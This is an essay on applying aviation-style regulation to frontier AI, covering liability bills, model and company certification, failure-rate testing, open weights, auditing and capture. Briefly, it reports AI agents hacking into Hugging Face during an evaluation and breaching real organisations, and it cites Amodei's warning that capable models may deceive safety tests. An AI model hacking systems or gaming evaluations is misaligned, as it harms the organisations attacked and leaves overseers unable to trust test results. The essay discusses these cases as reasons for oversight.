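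The fifth principle would let the government act earlier than the FRONTIER Act would. Under the act, the commerce secretary could use an emergency order only when a catastrophe was imminent, which may be hard to prove for a model that nobody outside the company has used. Under Amodei's plan, the agency would only have to show that the model had reached a certain capability level and that the required protections were missing.

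Amodei also wants "regulation in addition to existing product liability rules". Developers that fail to take reasonable care would still have to pay for the harm they cause, and complying with the new rules would not protect them from lawsuits. His position agrees with Shavell's finding that using both regulation and liability is generally best.

OpenAI also called for compulsory national safety rules in September 2026, according to Reuters. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes Amodei's plan as more detailed than the proposals of OpenAI and other large companies. It also reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning the release of "superintelligence" and pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

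### Approving the model or supervising the company

The idea of approving AI models the way regulators approve aircraft predates Amodei's essays. In *Certified Safe* (2024), Cole Salvador cited the FAA and the FDA as successful examples and worked out a similar procedure for the largest AI projects. A developer would need one approval before large-scale training and another before release, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards.

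Salvador also identified obstacles. The regulator would have to decide what counts as ready for release and find experiments reliable enough to show it. It would also have to keep the process cheap, exempt models that are clearly safe, and prevent developers from releasing models without permission. More than two years later, finding reliable experiments may still be the hardest of these, because there is no accepted way to calculate whether a model will stay within its authority, whereas an aircraft engineer can calculate whether a wing will flutter.

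In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that regulators should generally focus on the company rather than on each model or use. The rules would apply to companies with a characteristic such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A regulator could examine how a company manages risk as a whole, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and how its managers decide when to stop.

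One argument for this is that the amount of computing used in training has become a poor guide to what a model can do, since developers can also improve a model by giving it more computing time to answer. Another is that some dangers aren't specific to one model. If spies can steal weights from a developer, all of the developer's models are at risk.

An airline's operating certificate works in a similar way, with the FAA supervising the company instead of approving each flight. This approach suits developers that run their own models, because they are partly operators. The Colgan crash shows why such supervision matters, since the FAA's oversight of that airline hadn't kept up with the problems of growth.

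But airlines fly aircraft whose designs the FAA has already approved. A well-run company can still release a flawed model, just as Boeing produced MCAS despite its long experience. A spending threshold could also miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply by copying much of a larger rival's work. Regulating the company would therefore work better alongside testing the model than in place of it. Amodei's plan and the thresholds in Anthropic's framework both combine the two.

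### Bills that divide the liability

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat an AI system as a product and let injured people sue its developer for a defective design or an inadequate warning. A deployer would be liable in the developer's place mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Aviation treats a workshop that makes a major change to an aircraft in much the same way.

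Under that test, a hospital that used a scheduling agent as supplied would usually not be liable under the bill, even if it had given the agent far too much authority. The patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so someone else would have to help reintroduce it.

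Other bills respond to this year's hacking incidents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would create rights to sue both the operators and the developers of AI agents that hack into computers. The distinction between operator and developer would hardly matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI was both, but it would matter if a customer told their agent to ignore its limits and the agent then did the same thing.

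The EU is further ahead on makers' liability. Its revised product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product and apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The Commission also proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove that a provider's or deployer's fault caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Which causes the laws cover

Design flaws get the most attention. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangerous behaviour, and California requires developers to publish how they assess it. But these rules concentrate on very large harms. Deleting a customer's only backup, for example, is serious for the customer but falls far below California's threshold for a catastrophe. Developers don't need approval from any American regulator or the European Commission before releasing a frontier model, though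 the Commission can intervene.

Current law is less consistent about designs that make misuse easy. The EU ban on sexual deepfakes clearly requires suppliers to prevent foreseeable misuse, but only of that one kind. California requires developers to explain how they reduce catastrophic risks, including those from misuse. The EU's broader duty to consider foreseeable misuse of high-risk systems does not take effect for another year.

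Malicious operators are mostly a matter for criminal law. Hacking and fraud are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, but the law mainly punishes them afterwards. None of the laws in the table expressly requires developers to check who their customers are, as banks must, or to license people who want the most dangerous capabilities. Senator Mark Warner has proposed banning software designed to bypass AI safety controls, which would make some preparation for misuse illegal.

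The rules cover negligence least. Doctors, pilots and accountants still need their professional licences when they use AI, and anyone who carelessly injures another person may have to pay damages. Beyond that, few current rules require an organisation to train the people who use AI, limit what an agent may do without approval, or watch for mistakes. The EU has written such duties for high-risk systems but delayed them until December 2027. In the United States, Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for how organisations use agents securely, including through several layers of protection. Crowell & Moring's summary of the bill doesn't mention any duty to follow those standards.

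## Objections to applying the aviation model to AI

Most current AI laws and bills regulate developers, and some critics think legislators have chosen the wrong target. Others accept that frontier models need rules but doubt that aviation is a good guide to writing them.

### Regulating only the applications

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor, argued in Time in 2024 that rules should apply to AI applications rather than models, because the benefit or harm almost always comes from the application. He was opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He wrote that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, and that no motor maker can guarantee that nobody will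 use its product in a bomb.

Such rules can still be strict. An agency that understands hospitals can forbid an unreliable diagnostic tool whichever AI model it runs on, and can probably judge the tool better than an agency that understands only AI models.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that a model only turns one set of numbers into another, so developing it can't harm anyone until somebody uses it. He would make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would require safety checks before some of those connections. He also expects rules on development to backfire, because if only a few companies may hold the most powerful models, people who want power will try to take over those companies or steal from them.

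Ng's point about guarantees doesn't apply to SB 1047, because the bill didn't require one. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the final text, which the governor vetoed, required reasonable care, a standard that courts have applied for hundreds of years. A motor maker can do almost nothing to keep its motors out of bombs, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can watch for abuse. Amodei writes that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests.

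It is harder to settle whether some harms escape every rule on applications. If someone at home uses a model to plan the release of a virus, there is no product to inspect and no deployer to fine, and punishing the crime comes too late. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper Howard was answering, claimed that rules for particular sectors would probably leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed. Howard objected that the paper assumed this without studying it. His alternative is to secure the things an attacker needs, such as machines that print DNA. That would help, but it works best when there are few things to secure, and it would work less well against hacking because almost every organisation has computers that could be targeted.

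The incidents of 2026 also weaken Howard's claim that development is harmless. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Anthropic's models breached real organisations in the same way. Howard could reply that an evaluation is a kind of use, but then rules on use would have to cover what developers do on their own computers before release, and would look much like rules on development.

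Ng and Howard's argument for regulating uses rather than models still holds for most AI. If a model screens job applicants unfairly, the harm happens at a particular employer, and a regulator can deal with it there. The case for regulating models themselves rests on severe harms that nobody can reliably stop at the point of use, so it is much narrower than "AI needs an FAA" suggests.

### Motor or aircraft

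Like a motor, a frontier model has no single purpose, but it may contribute far more to a harmful use. A bomb-maker with a motor still needs explosives, a guidance system and the skill to put them together, and could easily find another motor. A frontier model might supply that skill, which is often the hardest part to obtain. It is also closer to a finished product, since its developer can offer it to the public as a chatbot or an agent without further work by anyone else.

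Aircraft engines are a better comparison than either. The FAA issues separate type certificates for them. The engine maker shows that the engine meets certain standards, and the aircraft maker must then show that the whole aircraft is safe with that engine installed. Aviation regulators therefore regulate the engine as well as the aircraft, because an engine failure could kill people.

A government could likewise test each frontier model for a few dangers that it would carry into any product, and leave other risks to the agencies that oversee sectors such as hospitals and banking. But most AI models, such as one that sorts emails, are more like ordinary motors. Ng's comparison fails only for the most capable models, which legislators currently identify mainly by the amount of computing used to train them.

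### No agreed failure rate

Aircraft makers must keep catastrophic failures rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By contrast, Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that neither the EU's AI Act nor any other major AI framework puts a number on acceptable risk or provides a way to check that a system meets it. Ordinary benchmarks are a poor substitute for such a standard. They cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after trivial changes to the wording or format.

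They propose a certificate with two stages. First, a public authority decides how often a system may fail and over what range of inputs. Then a tester estimates an upper limit on the true failure rate, without needing to see inside the system. For a network that recognises obstacles in front of a car, the test would go roughly like this:

1. Take a picture that the network classifies correctly and make many slightly altered copies.
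2. For each copy, record the network's confidence in its favourite wrong answer.
3. Check that these scores follow a bell curve, rescaling them if necessary.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross the danger threshold.
5. Repeat this for many pictures and average the results.

The bell curve lets the tester estimate very rare failures from a modest number of copies. As an invented example, suppose confidence in the wrong answer averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and becomes dangerous at 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a value drawn from a bell curve is that high about once in a billion times.

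But the tester has probably never seen a score anywhere near 0.50. The result depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption fails for some kinds of systems or inputs, such as language models reading sentences with random typing errors. On small aircraft collision avoidance networks, with about 300 artificial neurons, the method's estimates were within 1% of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. Nobody can calculate the exact answer for a frontier model, so nobody can check the estimate in the same way.

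The averaging step has a limit of its own. To control the error from testing only a sample of pictures, the method uses a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. If a tester averages *n* independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the average is wrong by more than *t* is at most

2e^(−2nt²)

To be 95% sure of an error no larger than one percentage point, the tester needs about 18,400 pictures. For an error no larger than one in a million, the tester needs about 1.8 trillion. The formula is therefore practical for showing that a system fails less than, say, once in fifty times, but not for showing that it meets aviation's limits.

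The method also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and it can't detect a system that reliably does the wrong thing. Levy and Perl write that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under aviation's software standard. That may be true even of the 737 MAX crashes, because the plane's MCAS flight-control software broadly did what Boeing had designed it to do. An AI system could likewise be correctly certified as meeting a bad specification.

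The objection has a partial answer for narrow systems such as automatic brakes, where everyone agrees what a failure is, but almost none for a general-purpose model. Regulators could still approve a system without a numerical limit. American officials certified aircraft for more than fifty years before the FAA began using numerical limits in 1982. They relied on engineering rules and judgement, as an AI regulator would have to at first.

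### Safety depends on the setting

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of an AI model. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal uses an email to trick people into giving away a password. A persuasive email written for a criminal may be much the same as one written for an ordinary company, so a model can't distinguish the two requests. The danger is in the link the sender adds later. To stop phishing by making the model refuse, a developer would also have to block many legitimate requests, whereas an email provider can scan the link.

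If this objection is right, an agency that tests a model by itself is measuring the wrong thing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept much of this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They write that risk "does not come from AI models alone" and want auditors to examine a company's software, hardware and management together.

Aircraft safety, like AI safety, depends on the setting. An airliner that is safe on a long dry runway may not be safe on a short icy one. The FAA therefore approves the design within stated limits and makes the airline and the pilot responsible for staying within them, so context is one reason aviation regulates both the design and the operator. Such limits are hard to write for AI. A flight manual can give a maximum speed and a maximum weight, but nobody can list the situations in which a general-purpose model is safe.

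Some test results apply across settings. If a model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus even when testers have removed its safeguards and given it good tools, it probably can't do so for anyone else. Evidence that a model *refuses* to help is much weaker, because a user can lie about the purpose or divide the task into innocent-looking parts. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore stronger against certifying a capable model as "safe" than against testing what it can do.

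### Weights that nobody can recall

Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse the release of a dangerous AI model as well as block it, much as regulators grounded the MAX. A release can't be reversed once a developer has published the weights because, as Howard stresses, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Brookings reported in 2024 that determined people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

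SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li objected that this would kill open-source AI, since developers don't control the copies other people have downloaded. Legislators clarified that the duty covered only models under the developer's control. This was fair to developers, but it left no way to shut down copies outside their control, which would be the hardest to deal with.

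Supporters of regulation can reply that the check before release matters more if nobody can recall the model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden danger that would cause $10 million of harm a month. If the developer can withdraw the model after two months, the expected harm is $200,000. If people keep using copies for five years, it is $6 million. A regulator could reasonably demand much stronger evidence of safety before a developer releases open weights than before it launches an online service.

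That would have drawbacks. Ng points out that open models let outside researchers find flaws and propose solutions, and give large companies some competition. A national rule also can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker repost critical of Amodei, reports him as saying that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a Chinese company then published its weights, the American approval requirement would have delayed the release of such a model by less than a year. Software companies could use that time to fix weaknesses, but only if they knew what to fix. This objection largely stands, and the problem it describes makes AI harder to regulate than aircraft.

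### More than a billion users

The FAA licenses fewer than a million pilots, including students. More than a billion people use AI, most of them without any training. If each had to take a two-hour test, a million examiners would need to work full-time for a year, and the test would soon be out of date.

AI users would be harder to license than drivers because they use the same model for very different tasks. Governments license hundreds of millions of drivers, so the number of users alone doesn't make licensing impossible. But driving is one skill, and it requires roughly the same knowledge from one town to another. No equivalent test exists for people who use the same model to write poems, check contracts and plan a diet.

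A regulator could require licences only for a few dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking tools, and put duties on the organisations that run agents. This would cover far fewer people than licensing every user. Ordinary users would remain unlicensed, which is probably right for someone who wants a recipe, but developers then couldn't assume a competent operator. Boeing was wrong about how trained pilots would respond to an emergency, and an AI developer has even less reason to expect an untrained user to notice a mistake and correct it in time. The large number of users is therefore a good reason not to license them all, and also a reason to put more of the burden on design.

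### Learning from accidents

Many aviation rules were written after crashes. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a hostile commentary, objects that the government has decades of experience studying why airplanes crash but no comparable experience with AI.

Aviation regulators learned from accidents, and learning about AI in the same way would be dangerous. Suppose a new technology has one disaster a year on average, and investigators learn enough from each one to halve the rate. The first four disasters would take about fifteen years (1 + 2 + 4 + 8), and the average wait for the next would be sixteen. If each disaster kills 200 people, the technology becomes much safer after 800 deaths. If each kills a million, reaching the same rate takes four million deaths, and even one such disaster would be unacceptable.

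Aviation learns from mistakes that hurt nobody as well as from crashes, though. NASA's reporting scheme collects such mistakes, and AI developers can also learn from small failures. The Hugging Face attack revealed how agents could work together in ways their developer hadn't intended, and no deaths have been reported.

Learning from near misses works when small and large accidents have similar causes. A pilot who misreads an altimeter and recovers has made the same mistake as one who misreads it and hits a hill. This may not hold for AI, because a future model could fail in a way that weaker models can't. The Patriot Post quotes Amodei's warning that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests and so may seem safe when they aren't. Evidence about safety could therefore become less reliable as models become more dangerous.

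The Patriot Post doubts that officials could judge an AI model better than its makers do. But it also quotes Amodei as saying that the industry understands only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models. If neither side understands the models well, officials' lack of understanding is not a good reason to trust the makers alone. Others think government approval is too weak a safeguard. Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts expect Amodei's plan to fail to stop the most dangerous advances. A company that could destroy a city by mistake shouldn't be allowed to learn by trial and error, even with a regulator watching, and aviation's history gives little reason to expect regulators to get the rules right the first time.

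### Regulators who depend on the companies

An AI regulator would need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would oversee. The FAA already relies on Boeing employees to make findings on its behalf for much the same reason. Howard warns that a board with the power to license frontier models might become the most powerful group in the world, so everyone with something to gain would try to influence it. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off.

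Using outside auditors doesn't automatically solve this. Hot Air claims that the auditors in Amodei's plan would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The column is a partisan attack, and its claims about individuals need independent checking. But AI safety is a small field, and it is reasonable to ask who pays the auditors and where they used to work.

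Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed answer. They want private auditors to have deep access to confidential information. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to go through a waiting period. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies, would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

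One proposal for auditing frontier AI developers defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and would be the starting point for frontier AI in general. The second is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and auditors at this level would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out that the company was hiding something important.

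The House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA. Today's AI auditors could not rule out a developer doing the same, which is a serious limitation of applying the aviation model to AI. In a related complaint, thezvi says he doesn't know how to specify a compulsory risk report that a company would find hard to game.

Audits of AI go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models or the software around them. They recommend automatic monitoring and a new review after any major change or serious incident. Aircraft designs change much more slowly, which gives the FAA time to examine each modification.

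Auditors need a public regulator that can act on what they find. The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, which voluntary evaluators at an AI company can't. Companies will try to influence the regulator. Independent auditors make this harder, because the regulator no longer relies on the company for all its information. They don't remove the risk, but neither would having no regulator, since the companies would then be judging themselves.

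### Rules that favour the largest companies

Compliance takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If tests and audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%. A large company might therefore welcome the rules, despite the inconvenience, because they could put smaller rivals out of business.

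Critics made this charge against Anthropic in early December 2026, after Amodei published his five principles. The main critic was David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised President Trump on AI. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations was about a hundredth of the level of leading models and could burden smaller developers. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean commentary, quotes him saying that a start-up that fine-tunes an open model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

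Sacks has an interest too, since he invests in start-ups. But Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, also warned in September that safety rules could create an oligopoly. His criticism is harder to dismiss because he would presumably profit if Anthropic's rivals struggled.

The charge fits some versions of the proposal better than others. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would exempt nearly all start-ups, because it covers only developers with very large AI revenues or research budgets. Sacks was describing a later draft bill, which may differ. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a similar claim about fine-tuning under SB 1047 in 2024. Brookings judged that claim mistaken, because the bill covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million.

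Legislators can fix much of this through drafting. SB 1047 based its threshold on the cost of training as well as the amount of computing, since computing gets cheaper and a threshold based only on the number of operations will eventually cover small companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks accepted in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. To that extent, he and Anthropic disagree about which companies the law should cover. Any exemption for small companies, however, could miss a dangerous model built cheaply.

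Delay is a separate problem. In August, Sacks called the idea of an FAA for AI "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and said that approvals would take years and let China win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes the remarks. Amodei has similar worries about medicine, where he writes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process and that AI will overload the system unless it changes. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so a review that long would amount to a ban. A legal deadline for the regulator would help, but legislators would have to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would reward developers for making their evidence hard to follow, while keeping the model blocked would bring back the delay.

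Large companies can also shape rules in ways that reduce their own burden. Anthropic asked for the amendment to SB 1047 that stopped California's attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices until a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Brookings thought this made the bill much less protective. The amendment shows how a company can support regulation while weakening its enforcement, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic wanted to hurt its rivals, because it helped every developer the bill covered. Karpf distrusts Amodei's influence as much as Sacks does, and concludes that the government needs stronger powers over the companies.
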